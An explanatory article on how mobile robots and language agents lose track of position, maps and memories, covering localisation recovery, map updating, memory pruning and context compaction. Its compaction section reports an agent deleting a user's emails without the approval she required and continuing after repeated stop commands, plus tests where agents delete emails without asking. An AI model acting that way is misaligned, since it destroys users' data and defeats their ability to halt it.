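*Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) describes software that keeps a probability for every position and heading the robot could have. For an area 30 metres square, with cells of 15 centimetres and headings 2 degrees apart, that makes 7.2 million combinations. After each sensor reading, the software multiplies the probability of each combination by the chance of getting that reading there, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Fox and colleagues point out that recovering from a wrong position is often harder than starting with no estimate, because nearly all the probability is assigned to places where the robot isn't.

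An example with only two possible places shows how slow the recovery can be. A robot is cleaning bedroom A, and its software gives odds of 99 to 1 that it is there. Somebody carries it to bedroom B, which has the same shape and a similar bed. Suppose that each view the camera now gets has a probability of 0.7 in bedroom B and 0.6 in bedroom A. With two rooms the rescaling cancels out, and each view simply multiplies the odds for A by 0.6/0.7:

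odds for A after n views = 99 × (0.6 / 0.7)ⁿ

After ten views the odds are 21 to 1 for bedroom A, a probability of about 95%, even though each view was more likely in bedroom B. After 20 views the probability has fallen to 82%. The software needs about 30 views to reach even odds, and about 60 to give bedroom B the probability it originally gave bedroom A.

The software multiplies correctly, but it still uses the 99 to 1 odds from before the move, which don't allow for somebody carrying the robot away.

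The calculation also assumes that the views are independent, so the robot has to move between them. Thirty pictures taken while it stands still contain little more information than one, and software that counts them separately calculates far too high a confidence.

Software that uses particles can do worse. With 100 particles and odds of 99 to 1 against bedroom B, only one particle might be in that room. When the software randomly draws the next 100, it will leave that one out about 37% of the time. If that happens, nothing the robot sees can make the software consider bedroom B again until it adds new particles there.

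Suppose the robot has a correct record that the medicine is on a shelf in bedroom A. If it is in bedroom B but its position estimate places it in bedroom A, it would go to the matching shelf in bedroom B, find no medicine and perhaps report that somebody had moved it. Any record it saved while the estimate was wrong would also name the wrong room.

### Recovering the position

The simplest remedy is to spread the estimate over the whole map again. In the example, the software would return to even odds, and the same ten views would then give bedroom B a probability of 82%. A milder remedy is to cap the software's confidence. If the odds for bedroom A could never exceed 9 to 1, the robot would need about 14 views instead of 30 to reach even odds.

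The software needs a test for when to do this. In a patent, Neato Robotics proposes adding test particles with headings that are deliberately wrong by about 30 to 60 degrees. These normally match the laser readings worse than the ordinary particles do. If they start to match about as well, none of the candidate positions fits well and the robot is probably lost. The software can then stop updating the map, add particles and allow for larger errors. The patent gives no success rate, and the test would probably miss the bedroom case. The wrong position in bedroom A fits the readings almost as well as the right one in bedroom B, so the test particles would still match worse than the ordinary ones.

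Spreading the position estimate too readily also causes errors. When visitors stand around a robot, its laser readings stop matching the map even if its position estimate is correct. Fox and colleagues studied this with data from Rhino, a guide robot in a museum in Bonn. In a busy period, software that used every reading had the wrong position 26.8% of the time. Two filters reduced this to about 1%. The distance filter dropped readings that were shorter than the map predicted, as when a person blocks the laser. The entropy filter dropped readings that made the software less certain of its position.

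The researchers then altered the recorded data so that the robot suddenly faced another way, usually at a slightly different spot, without passing this on to the software. In data from a quiet period, recovery took 237 seconds on average with no filter and 188 seconds with the distance filter. With the entropy filter it took 1,779 seconds, about half an hour, because that filter threw away the readings that could have corrected the position. It would be a poor choice for a household robot that people often pick up.

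*Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (Bilevich, Buber and Halperin, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids the problem by searching the whole map every time, using only 16 distance measurements per search. The software divides all possible positions and headings into boxes, discards those where too few of the distances could match, splits the remaining boxes and repeats. It lets 20% to 30% of the distances disagree with the map, because people and moved chairs may be in the way. The software makes a new list of possible positions with each set of measurements, so an earlier mistake can't rule out the right one.

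Bilevich and colleagues tested the method on a small iRobot robot with a laser mounted on top. They started it from a known position, then picked it up and put it down in ten different places while people stood nearby. They also ran nav2-amcl, a common particle-based tool, and set it to search the whole map as soon as the robot was on the floor. In an apartment of about 70 square metres, the new method settled on a position in all ten placements, after 12.3 seconds on average, while nav2-amcl did so in two. On an office floor of about 600 square metres, the new method again settled on a position in all ten, and nav2-amcl in none. A gap this large is unlikely to be luck, but the researchers were testing their own method, and nav2-amcl might have done better with a different set-up.

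Two rooms with the same measurements would still be a problem. The new method lists every place that fits, then ranks them by how well they continue the robot's earlier path. If someone carried the robot from one bedroom to a near-identical one, the method could therefore still rank the original bedroom first.

Distinctive landmarks help in this case. Suppose bedroom B has a red wardrobe, which the recognition software reports in 70% of views there and, by mistake, in 1% of views in bedroom A. One sighting divides the odds for bedroom A by 70, from 99 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. After a second independent sighting, the odds are about 50 to 1 in favor of bedroom B. Two views of the wardrobe shift the odds more than 50 ordinary views do. A wardrobe is also a better landmark than a laundry basket, which somebody may carry to bedroom A.

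A robot can also use the shape of the room as a landmark. In *Localization and mapping using physical features*, a patent text, a robot whose confidence has fallen below a set limit goes to where it expects to find a stretch of path it has followed before. It follows the path there and compares its shape with the earlier one. If they match, the robot has recovered its position and returns to where it left off. The robot makes this check only if its confidence falls, and in the bedroom example confidence was still 95% after ten views.

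The most reliable remedy is for the owner to put the robot back on its dock. The software then replaces its estimated position with the dock's position on the saved map. This works only if the dock hasn't moved since the robot made the map. If someone has moved it to another wall, the robot starts its next run with high confidence in the wrong position.

### How a wrong position spoils the map

The laser measures the distance from the robot to a wall, and the software draws the wall at that distance from the robot's estimated position. If the estimate is half a metre off, the wall on the map is too. The map then shows the wall twice, or a room overlapping the hall. *Safe and Robust Map Updating For Long-Term Operations in Dynamic Environments* (2023) notes that updating a map from a wrong position can prevent the robot from localising at all. The software compares new readings with the faulty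 map, matches them poorly or wrongly, and may add further errors.

*Mapping Stasis for Mobile Cleaning Robot* describes how a map can become wrong when a robot gets stuck. Its wheels keep turning against a chair leg, and the software counts the turns as distance travelled. The calculated position moves through the wall, and the map may end up with a floor area that doesn't exist. On later runs the robot may try to reach this area, fail and waste its battery.

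The proposed remedy is to compare camera images. If the wheels turn but the images stay the same, the robot is stuck. A stuck robot often wobbles, which makes one image differ from the next, so the software also compares each image with older ones. It can then set the false distance to zero, delete the false area from the map or send the robot to a known corner to check its position. The correction is only approximate because the software keeps or discards each stretch of travel as a whole, and the robot may have got stuck halfway along one.

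Tilt can also create false walls. If a laser 8 centimetres above the floor tips forward by 3 degrees, its beam hits the floor about 1.5 metres ahead, and the software may record a wall there. According to a Neato Robotics patent, the wheels often slip at the same moment, as when the robot climbs over uneven floor. The patent suggests using a tilt sensor and discarding laser data until the robot is level again. It also treats a sudden change across a large part of the map as a sign of tilt, since a person or a pet would normally change only a small part.

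### How far to trust the newest view

If a robot never updates its map, the map gradually stops matching the home. Replacing old observations with new ones on every run also fails eventually, because each new view goes into the map at a slightly wrong position and the next run uses it as a reference. If every update moved a wall by 1 centimetre in a random direction, the typical error after 100 updates would be about 10 centimetres. It would be 1 metre if all the errors were in the same direction.

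In *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments*, Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues (2019) compared such policies over three months in a small forest park in Czechia. They guided a tracked robot carrying a camera once round a short loop, and the robot saved 32 small maps. It then covered the route 178 times by day and by night, in sunshine and light rain. The researchers later replayed the images through each policy and compared the steering corrections with ones people had worked out by hand.

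The map that never changed was stable, but it failed when day turned to night. The map that kept only the latest view did surprisingly badly. Its drift was hard to notice at first and became serious after many trips, so a test lasting a few days might have missed it. A single failure, such as a blocked camera, could also spoil the map by making the robot replace good landmarks with misplaced ones.

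The best policy predicted which visual details the robot would be able to see at a given time of day. The next best scored each detail on how well it had worked before. In their best settings, both policies replaced only 5% of a map's details on each trip. They also penalised a detail only when the software had matched it wrongly, not when it was out of sight. This would make sense in a home too, because a picture on the wall may be invisible in the evening but useful again in the morning.

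The ranking may not carry over to a living room, because a forest path has changing leaves and light but no furniture. But a study of a car had a similar result. *An Experimental Evaluation of Robustness and Precision for Long-term LiDAR-based Localization* (2020) used data from 23 days and passed each day's updated map on to the next. The spread of the sideways errors grew from about 5 to about 12 centimetres when the software could change the whole map, but the errors stayed stable when it updated everything except fixed structures. A home robot could similarly keep the walls fixed and update the furniture, provided its software can tell them apart, but a tall bookcase may look just like a wall until the owner moves it.

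### Keeping room names on a changing map

An owner who asks a robot to clean the kitchen relies on a name attached to an area of the map. The software has to move the name along with the area whenever the map shifts. Narayana and colleagues studied this at iRobot, whose cleaning robots update their maps after every run.

The software first tracks the corners of each room and the dividing lines between rooms along with the visual landmarks. After the run, it treats obstacles near an old room boundary as walls and those in the middle of a room as clutter. It works out the new walls, attaches each dividing line to the nearest wall and rebuilds the rooms. It then compares each room with its previous version, and the update passes if the overlap is more than half the area of each.

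This procedure failed in 20.92% of a sample of 425 runs by 25 robots. Common causes included gaps in walls, which made two rooms run into each other, and newly discovered passages between rooms. The researchers added a separate layer to the map, where the software could fill small gaps using the old map. This cut failures to 11.06%. Letting the software add temporary dividing lines cut them to 1.41%, or six runs. The patches don't alter the map that the robot steers by, so filling a gap in the layer doesn't block a real opening. The software also limits the size of the patches, because patching the whole map would only reproduce the old one.

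When an update still fails the check, the robot goes back to its previous map and loses what it learned on that run. At a failure rate of 1.41%, this would happen about five times a year to a robot that cleans daily. That seems acceptable in order to keep the room names.

But the figure measures whether rooms resemble their previous versions, which is easier than matching the actual home. Under the 50% rule, a mapped room could lose a tenth of its area on each of seven runs, pass every time and end up at less than half its original size. Comparing each new map with the first good one, or with one the owner has approved, would catch this.

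In *Lifelong mapping in the wild* (2023), Banerjee, Lisin and colleagues tested ways to keep maps stable and accurate over time, using thousands of robots. Two of the researchers, Nardelli and Fong, had also worked on the iRobot study. The scale matters because a fault that affects one home in a thousand would probably appear in a sample of several thousand homes but most likely not in a sample of 25. The same line of work also covers which stored camera views a robot should delete as its map grows.

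### "My robot forgot my house"

An owner with this complaint may have any of four problems, and only two of them involve a missing map.

| State of the map | What the owner may notice | What to check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saved | The app has never shown a complete map | Did the robot finish its first mapping run? | Map again with the doors open and a full battery |
| Deleted or replaced | Yesterday's map is gone, often after a reset or an update | Does the app or the maker's server hold an older version? | Restore that version |
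| Present but not matched | The app still shows the map, but the robot is in the wrong place on it or starts a new one | Does the robot work normally when it starts from its dock? | Return it to the dock |
| Distorted | Walls appear twice, or rooms overlap | Is the map wrong everywhere or only in one area? | Restore an older version |

A damaged file can produce the same empty screen as a deleted one. A reset is not always the cause, since the older Xiaomi cleaner that Giese and Wegemer examined kept its data after being reset.

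Makers' support pages confirm that owners run into these problems. Ecovacs' *After the robot has created a map and started cleaning* (2021) explains why a robot loses its map or starts again. It recommends opening all the doors and charging the battery so that the robot can finish mapping in one go, which addresses incomplete maps. It also tells owners not to move the robot often during cleaning, and to put it back where it was after emptying the dust bin, which addresses lost positions. If the map is already lost, the owner can return the robot to its dock, if the dock hasn't been moved, and the robot will announce that it is restoring the map. In that case the robot probably still had the map but couldn't match it to the room.

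Ecovacs has a separate support page for distorted maps, *What should I do if my robot is experiencing map confusion* (2024). Owners have also asked other makers for a preview of each new map before it replaces a good one, or for a map history that would let them undo a bad update. These sources don't show how common the problems are, because a company may write a support page after a handful of calls, and owners whose robots work have little reason to post about them. Estimating a rate would require a maker to publish the number of lost or distorted maps and the number of robots in use.

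### Repair, restore or start again

Before changing anything, the owner should rule out a simple position error by putting the robot on its dock and starting a short run. If the robot then finds its way, the map is fine, and deleting it would have destroyed good data because of a fault that ends once the robot works out its position again.

*Repair* suits a map that is wrong in one area, such as a false room behind a wall. The owner or the software removes the bad part, and the rest of the map keeps its names and settings. Repair is a poor choice if the whole map is warped or rotated, because correcting one wall puts it out of line with the next.

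Restoring an older version makes sense if the map was good last month and the home hasn't changed much since. The owner loses whatever the robot has learned since then and may lose some settings. According to Ecovacs' current page, room names, furniture and custom cleaning settings return to their state at the time of the backup. An earlier version of the page, *What should I do if my robot is experiencing map confusion* (2023), warned that restoring a map would erase the cleaning schedule and some settings. The result apparently depends on the software version, so it is safer to photograph the settings first.

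A no-go zone is an area that the owner has marked on the map for the robot to avoid, such as the floor around a pet's water bowl. The software saves the zone as map coordinates, so it covers the right area only while the map lines up with the room. If a new map is turned by 10 degrees relative to the old one, a zone 6 metres from the turning point ends up about a metre away, and the robot may drive into the bowl. A map restored from a backup may also lack zones that the owner drew later. The owner should check every zone before the robot next runs unattended, even if the restored map looks right.

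Ecovacs advises starting a new map as the last step, if restoring the old one doesn't help. A new map is also the right choice after a move to another home or major building work, because no older version fits the new layout. The owner should expect to name the rooms and draw the no-go zones again.

A new map causes more trouble for a robot that fetches things than for a vacuum. The robot's note about the medicine may give a position such as 4.2 metres ahead and 1.1 metres to the left, measured on the old map. On a new map with a different starting point, those numbers may lead to the middle of the hall, even if the medicine hasn't moved. If each note also included the name of the room and a photograph of the shelf, the robot could search by those instead. Software can also convert the saved positions by lining up the walls of the old and new maps, so the robot should keep a copy of the old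 map until this is done.

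## Forgetting by design: pruning, summaries and compaction

Robots and language agents also lose records when nothing has gone wrong. Their designers make them delete some records and shorten others because a machine that runs for months can't keep everything. A robot may then delete its only record of where it saw a pill box.

### Limits on storage and computing time

Suppose a robot saves an observation every ten seconds for 12 hours a day, or 4,320 a day. If each includes a 100-kilobyte photograph, the robot adds 432 megabytes a day and fills an 8-gigabyte chip in under three weeks.

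Text takes much less space. *eMEM* (Rasheed and Kabtoul, 2026) describes a robot memory system that saves written observations, each with a time, a position and a list of 384 numbers for searching by meaning. In the paper's measurements, 100,000 observations took up about 223 megabytes, and a million would take an estimated 2.2 gigabytes. The robot in the example would need more than seven months to collect that many.

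Computing time can be the tighter limit. eMEM rebuilds its index of positions at every start, which took 0.4 seconds with 10,000 observations and more than 5 seconds with 100,000. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) write in *MEM* that a robot moving its arms has a few hundred milliseconds to process its camera images. When they fed past images into their model one by one, it became too slow after only a few.

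### iRobot's rule for deleting views

A cleaning robot that navigates by camera recognises places by matching new images with stored views. Each view is a set of visual points whose positions the software estimates from a pair of video frames. A hall looks different in lamplight or after somebody has moved the coat stand, so the robot keeps storing new views of places it already knows. Extra views help at first because they make the robot more likely to recognise a place. Eventually there are so many that searching them takes too long, or the software runs out of memory and crashes.

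At iRobot, Banerjee, Connolly and colleagues (2019), in *View management for lifelong visual maps*, found that a map could grow to as many as 1,500 views. They designed a rule for deleting some of them after a run. It keeps every view that the robot created on that run and saw at least once. It gives each older view a score:

score = W₁ × R + W₂ × (sightings on this run / most sightings of any view on this run) + W₃ × (runs with a sighting / runs since the robot saved the view)

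R is 1 if the robot used the view to find its position on a saved map, and 0 if it didn't. The weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ set how much each part counts. The threshold is a quarter of the highest possible score, so with weights of 0, 1 and 3, the highest score is 4 and the threshold is 1.

For example, a view that the robot didn't see on this run but saw on 2 of the last 20 scores 0 + 3 × 2/20 = 0.3, so the software may delete it. The most frequent view on this run came up 20 times. Another view came up 5 times, and the robot has seen that view on 10 of 20 runs, so it scores 5/20 + 3 × 10/20 = 1.75 and stays.

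Before deleting a low-scoring view, the software counts the nearby views that face a similar way. If there are too few, it keeps the view. Without this check, deletions could remove every view from part of the map, and the robot would have to cross that area without correcting its position.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the rule by replaying daytime and night-time recordings from a robot vacuum. They first ran 22 recordings from one home, varying the weights and leaving out the neighbour check. Three of the results show the trade-off.

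| Weights (W₁, W₂, W₃) | Average distance before the robot recognised an older view | Views added per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1.43 m | 0.7 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.60 m | 15.2 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.73 m | 4.1 |

With weights of 0, 1 and 0, only the current run counts. The map hardly grows, but the robot travels about twice as far before it recognises anything from an earlier run. Weights of 0, 1 and 3 give nearly the best recognition with about a quarter of the growth.

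The neighbour check gave a smaller benefit. Without it, the robot travelled 11.8 metres on average before it found its position on the saved map. With the settings the researchers chose for their longest tests, it travelled 9.7 metres. Three of the 12 settings they tried increased the distance, so the check needs tuning.

The longest tests covered 100 runs in each of four environments. The number of views levelled off after five to ten runs, usually at 300 or fewer, and the robot could still find its position. But the researchers reused some recordings to reach 100 runs, so the same lighting kept coming back. In a real home, a rare condition may not return for months.

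On the ninth run in one environment, for example, the light was very different from before. The robot recognised only a handful of older views and travelled much further between them. It added new views in that light and had no trouble afterwards.

The rule could delete those new views again before the robot needs them. Suppose a robot cleans after dark on Sundays and in daylight every other day, and can recognise one view of the hall only by lamplight. With weights of 0, 1 and 3, the view could score as much as 1 + 3/7 = 1.43 on a Sunday, enough to keep it, but only 0.43 on Monday. The neighbour check may not help, because it compares positions and directions, not lighting, and the hall may have plenty of daytime views. The view could be gone by the next Sunday. In their longest tests, the researchers used a weight of 1.5 for R and a threshold of 1.375, which would protect the lamplight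 view only if it had helped the robot find its position on a saved map.

A robot vacuum that loses a stored view can record a new one, usually after a few metres of less certain navigation, but a robot that deletes its record of this morning's delivery can't recreate it.

### Short notes in place of long video

Household robots need to keep track of what they have already done. Torne and colleagues, mostly at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, built a system called MEM that keeps recent events as video and older ones as text. The part that controls the arms receives up to 54 seconds of recent images. Another part reads the current image, the task and its own earlier notes, then chooses the next step and rewrites the notes. After the note "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter", it might add that the robot has picked up a bowl.

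The researchers trained this part on examples written by a language model. They gave the model the steps of a recorded task, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to summarise whatever was still relevant to the rest and remove or compress everything else. In their example, a note about a green, a blue and a yellow bowl becomes "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet". This summary is enough to finish tidying, but it can't help if somebody later asks for the blue bowl.

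To test the system, the researchers had robots clean a kitchen and fetch everything needed for five recipes, with ten attempts at each. These tasks could require up to 15 minutes of memory. The same robot model struggled without memory. Removing only the video also made the results worse, because the robot could wipe one surface indefinitely without registering how long it had been wiping. Without the notes, the robot had more trouble keeping track of the recipe or remembering to close doors.

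A plain list of all previous steps worked significantly worse than the compressed notes. In the training data, people demonstrated the tasks with almost no mistakes, so "pick up bowl" normally appeared once. If the robot missed the bowl three times, its list looked unlike anything in training. The compressed notes didn't change until the robot was holding the bowl.

This is a good reason to leave failed attempts out of the notes a robot acts on, but not to delete them everywhere. If the robot drops the pill box twice before handing it over, its notes may record only the delivery, which won't help if the owner asks why there is a tablet under the table. A robot could keep short notes for choosing its next step and a full log for answering questions.

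MEM's memory covers a single task, so Torne and colleagues didn't test whether a robot could answer a question at noon about what happened at eight that morning. They leave memory over weeks or months to future work.

### Deleting the text and keeping the summary

eMEM is meant for robots that run for much longer. While the robot works on a task, eMEM saves its observations as text. When the task ends, a language model summarises them, and writes more than one summary if there was a pause of over 30 minutes. For a while, the robot can search both the summary and the original observations. Later, a clean-up program deletes the text and the search numbers of all observations above a certain age and leaves only the summary searchable. The default age is one hour, although Rasheed and Kabtoul note that a deployed robot might use days.

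Suppose the robot sees the pill box at 8:10 while tidying the hall, and finishes tidying at 8:30. With the default setting, the clean-up program may delete that observation soon after 9:10. At noon, the robot may have only a summary such as "tidied the hall and put away the shoes".

eMEM has a partial safeguard, because it also keeps a list of objects with their positions and the times of the first and last sightings. The pill box could still be on this list at noon. But when eMEM matches a new sighting with an object already on the list, it averages the positions. If somebody moves the box from a shelf to a table 3 metres away, the saved position could end up somewhere between them. The list also has no entry for an action such as handing over the medicine.

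Observations made outside a task are at greater risk of being lost. eMEM groups them by location and summarises each group. An observation that fits no group stays unchanged until the clean-up program deletes its text, so it may never be summarised.

Rasheed and Kabtoul tested how well the system retains information in 20 simulated homes. They asked 480 yes-or-no questions about objects after delays ranging from an hour to a year, moving the simulated clock forward and running the clean-up between questions. The system recognised objects it had seen equally well after every delay. It also wrongly reported about 15.5% of absent objects as present, and this rate didn't rise with time.

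The test used objects that appeared in only one room, which suits a system with a list of objects. It provides little evidence about whether the summaries preserve times, colours or completed actions. A year on a simulated clock is also easier than a year of actual use, which would add many thousands of similar observations.

### Learning what to forget

The owner's judgment may be a better guide than a fixed rule to which details matter. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the humanoid robot ARMAR-7 that learns this from complaints. The system arranges the robot's history as a tree, with single observations at the bottom, events and goals above them, and summaries of longer periods at the top.

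Every entry has an expiry time. A single observation might last 15 minutes and a goal one day, while higher summaries last longer. When an entry expires, a language model reads it along with a list of rules about what matters to the user, and gives it a relevance score. The software then calculates a new expiry time:

new expiry time = old expiry time + relevance × default lifetime

If the new time has also passed, the software deletes the entry, so a score of 0 means immediate deletion. The model can also keep an entry forever.

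With a lifetime of 15 minutes, an observation of the pill box at 8:10 a.m. expires at 8:25. If the software checks it at 8:30, a relevance score of 4 adds an hour, so the observation lasts until 9:25. But the real robot ran its forgetting process at night and in quiet moments. If the robot were busy all day and the first check came at 11 p.m., the software would delete the observation despite its score of 4. To prevent that, the model would have to give it a score of at least 59 or choose to keep it forever.

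The rules come from the user. If the user asks about a forgotten event and says it was important, a language model adds or changes a rule. One rule in the tests required the robot to always keep the exact time it saw the medicine. The rules are in ordinary language, so a person can read and correct them, but the language model can get them wrong or delete one by mistake.

The researchers tested the system in two rounds on simulated household recordings. They asked about an event after the default lifetime of its details had passed, told the system to remember such things in future, and later asked about a similar event. They compared it with a tree and a plain list of the robot's past goals, neither of which forgot anything. The table gives the share of correct answers in each round, for histories of 5 and 25 recordings. The last column gives the number of tokens (words or parts of words)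 the language model processed to answer a question.

| System | 5 recordings | 25 recordings | Tokens to answer, 25 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with learned forgetting | 20%, then 34% | 14%, then 20% | 10,200 |
| Tree without forgetting | 48%, then 28% | 26%, then 22% | 11,100 |
| Plain list without forgetting | 54%, then 58% | 70%, then 72% | 37,000 |

Bärmann and colleagues report a 70% improvement, from 20% to 34% in the shorter histories, so the system did learn from the feedback. But its first answers were far worse than those of the systems that kept everything, because it had already deleted the details. A rule learned from feedback only takes effect the next time, which is too late for a person who needs to know whether she has had her tablets.

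The tree without forgetting got worse in the second round, probably because it held more entries that a search could confuse. This supports the argument that deleting irrelevant records can improve answers. The plain list's results weaken this argument, since the list also kept everything and was by far the most accurate, although it used over three times as many tokens. Some of the errors must therefore come from the tree and its summaries. In the longer histories, the software also used about 1.4 million tokens to decide what to delete, although a robot can do this work overnight.

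On recordings from the real robot, the system with forgetting answered 6 of 50 questions correctly in the first round and 10 of 50 in the second. The tree without forgetting answered 18 correctly in the first round and 11 in the second. These numbers are too small to rank the two systems in the second round.

The team also ran the system live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. In one exchange, the robot said it had met at least one person but had no further details, and the user replied that this would have been important. Later, the robot reported that it had met Leonard in the kitchen on the afternoon of December 23, 2025.

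### Images, descriptions and selective storage

All these summaries depend on a guess about what will be asked later. If an image is saved, a model can look at it again once the question is known. This may be why saved images beat written descriptions in the main tests by Wang and colleagues. The images helped most with finding objects and telling similar ones apart.

Saving images also had lower computing costs than saving descriptions. While the robot was gathering experience, the language model cost $9.30 per 1,000 steps with images and between $11.08 and $12.09 with descriptions, because the model had to write each description. These figures exclude storage, which costs less for text.

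A robot could save space by keeping only the useful images. When Wang and colleagues had a model choose which to keep, it kept between 8% and 55% of them, depending on how the memory was organised, and the average success rate fell in every case. The model had to choose from the text records alone. A model that also had access to the images might choose better, but it would still have to choose before future requests were made.

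The model also lost information when the researchers joined 10 or 11 tasks into one history, which exceeded the 20,000-character limit on written memory. A simple running transcript then performed much worse because the software cut off its oldest entries. Those entries included the step numbers that the model needed to request old images, so it could no longer retrieve them even though they were still in storage.

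The researchers also tried their set-up on a real robot, which succeeded in both demonstrations. In one, it moved a lemon to another table, correctly recalled that the lemon had been on an orange plate, and fetched the apple that had been to its right. However, the team had labelled the objects on the map by hand.

### Compaction and lost instructions

A language agent can fill its context window during a single long task. In a process called compaction, a model summarizes the history when it becomes too long, and the agent continues with the summary instead. The original messages may still exist in a file outside the window.

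Suppose a woman tells her robot at breakfast to tidy the flat and to bring her tablets only after she has eaten. By ten o'clock, its context window is full of images and messages about cups and laundry. A summary might read, "Tidying the flat. Tablets still to be delivered." Both statements are true, but they omit the condition about eating, so a robot that relied on them could bring the tablets too early.

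Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported a similar failure in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on a small computer in her home. According to Willison (2026), who reproduced her posts, she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. She said the agent lost her instruction during compaction, and it began deleting emails. Her screenshot shows her telling it to stop several times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it continued. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

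It is unclear how much she lost. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) says the agent deleted her entire inbox, while *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. One command in the screenshot targeted emails from before February 15 that were not on a list to keep, so it would have spared some of her emails.

Yue also attributes the incident to compaction. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but might have missed some. She hadn't worked that part out. An instruction lost in compaction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. Her account is plausible, but confirming it would require the agent's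 summary.

Controlled tests show that compaction removes instructions like hers. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a summary leaves out the need for approval and presents the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without asking. In coding tasks with instructions from real users, summaries kept at most 28.6% of such conditions.

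*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found smaller losses. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth. If every compaction removed a third of the remaining rules, almost none would be left after ten. Rules that survive the first compaction therefore seem fairly likely to survive later ones, perhaps because each summary copies them from the previous one, so the first compaction deserves the closest check.

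In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. But forcing compaction earlier barely changed the agents' scores on benchmark tasks, so a designer who looked only at those scores could easily miss the problem. An agent can often recover facts about a program from its files, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation.

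### Protecting what the machine must keep

A program can pin standing instructions by keeping them outside the summary and putting them back into the context window, word for word, after every compaction. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary summaries kept an average of 17% of users' conditions in one set of tests, while extracting and pinning them separately preserved most. The program can only pin instructions it recognises, and a remark such as "I usually eat first" may be an instruction without sounding like one. Pinned instructions also need an end date, or the robot may keep following a diet that the user has stopped.

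Pinning ensures that the model can read an instruction, but not that it will follow it. The software that carries out serious actions should do the checking. An email program can block all deletions until the user presses a button, and a robot's medicine drawer can stay locked until the user confirms. These checks work even if the instruction is missing from every summary.

Some records should never expire. A log entry with the time and outcome of a delivery might take up 200 bytes, or about 0.7 megabytes a year at ten deliveries a day, so there is little reason to delete it. The robot can save far more space by deleting images of empty corridors. Designers should choose the protected records in advance, because a system that learns what to keep only from complaints has to lose something important before anyone complains.

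Each summary should also link to the records behind it. If the summary says "morning tasks done", the robot can follow the link to the log and check whether the tasks included the medicine. eMEM saves such links, but after the clean-up they lead to observations that no longer have their text. Moving old originals to a larger, slower store would keep the links useful. If there is no room for that, the robot could keep one image or log entry for each important claim in the summary.

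When Bärmann and colleagues' system deletes a record, it leaves a placeholder that shows which period it has forgotten. A robot that finds nothing between eight and nine might otherwise conclude that it didn't bring the medicine. The placeholder lets it answer that it no longer has the details for that hour, and the person can count her tablets. The placeholder also keeps one line of the old summary, but the software hides this line from the model that answers questions. When neighbouring placeholders merge, the robot can still tell that something is missing, but it can't tell as precisely when the missing events happened.

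## Records that are kept but not found, or no longer true

Suppose the robot saved the note "white box on hall shelf" at ten past eight. At noon the note is still intact, and a woman asks for her medicine, which is in the box. A search for "medicine" may miss the note. Or the robot may find the note and go to the shelf, although somebody moved the box to the kitchen at nine.

A retrieval miss happens when a system fails to find a record it has kept, and a stale record is one that is no longer true. The two can occur together, when a search misses the new record and returns the old one.

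### Searching by similar meaning

Many memory systems search their notes by comparing lists of numbers. A program called an embedding model turns each note into a list of several hundred numbers, known as a vector. It gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The software turns the question into a vector as well and returns the notes whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

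similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they have little in common. In a simplified example, each vector has only two numbers and a length of 1. If "medicine" is (0.8, 0.6) and a note about cough syrup is (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If "white box on hall shelf" is (0, 1), its similarity to "medicine" is only 0.6. If the software passes only the five best notes to the language model, and five notes about cough syrup, plasters and doctor's appointments score higher, the model never receives the note about the white box.

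The fault in this example is in the note, which omits the box's contents; the search itself worked correctly. Rasheed and Kabtoul found similar misses in eMEM, a robot memory system that replaces old observations with summaries. A question about when the robot last saw the stool failed because the vision model had described the stool as "bar seating". Such mismatches were the most common pattern among eMEM's low scores.

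A robot can search again with other words, such as "tablets", "pills" and "small box", but this also brings up more irrelevant notes. It helps more if the person once said that the white box holds her medicine and the robot saved that remark in its note about the box.

### When the search skips stored notes

Comparing a question with every stored vector takes longer as the store grows, so many systems use an approximate search. The method in eMEM links each vector to some of its near neighbours to form a network. A search starts at one vector, moves to neighbours that are closer to the question and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. It stops when the remaining candidates are all further away than those on the list. The search misses the best match if it stops before reaching that part of the network. A longer list makes it explore more of the network.

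Rasheed and Kabtoul measured these misses with random vectors, comparing the approximate search's results for 500 random queries with those from a search of the whole store. The table shows the share of the ten true best matches that the approximate search found.

| Stored vectors | List of 16 | List of 50 (default) | List of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
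| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

With 100,000 vectors and the default setting, the search found on average fewer than one of the ten best matches. A robot that stores 4,320 observations a day, as in the earlier storage example, would reach 100,000 in just over three weeks.

But random vectors are harder to search than real descriptions. Each vector in the test had 384 numbers, and the similarity between two random vectors of that length is typically within about 1/√384, or 0.05, of zero. Nearly all the vectors are therefore about equally far from the question, and the links do little to guide the search. Real notes form groups because, for example, descriptions of kitchens resemble each other. The search should therefore do much better with real notes, but nobody has yet repeated the test with a robot's own notes to measure how much better.

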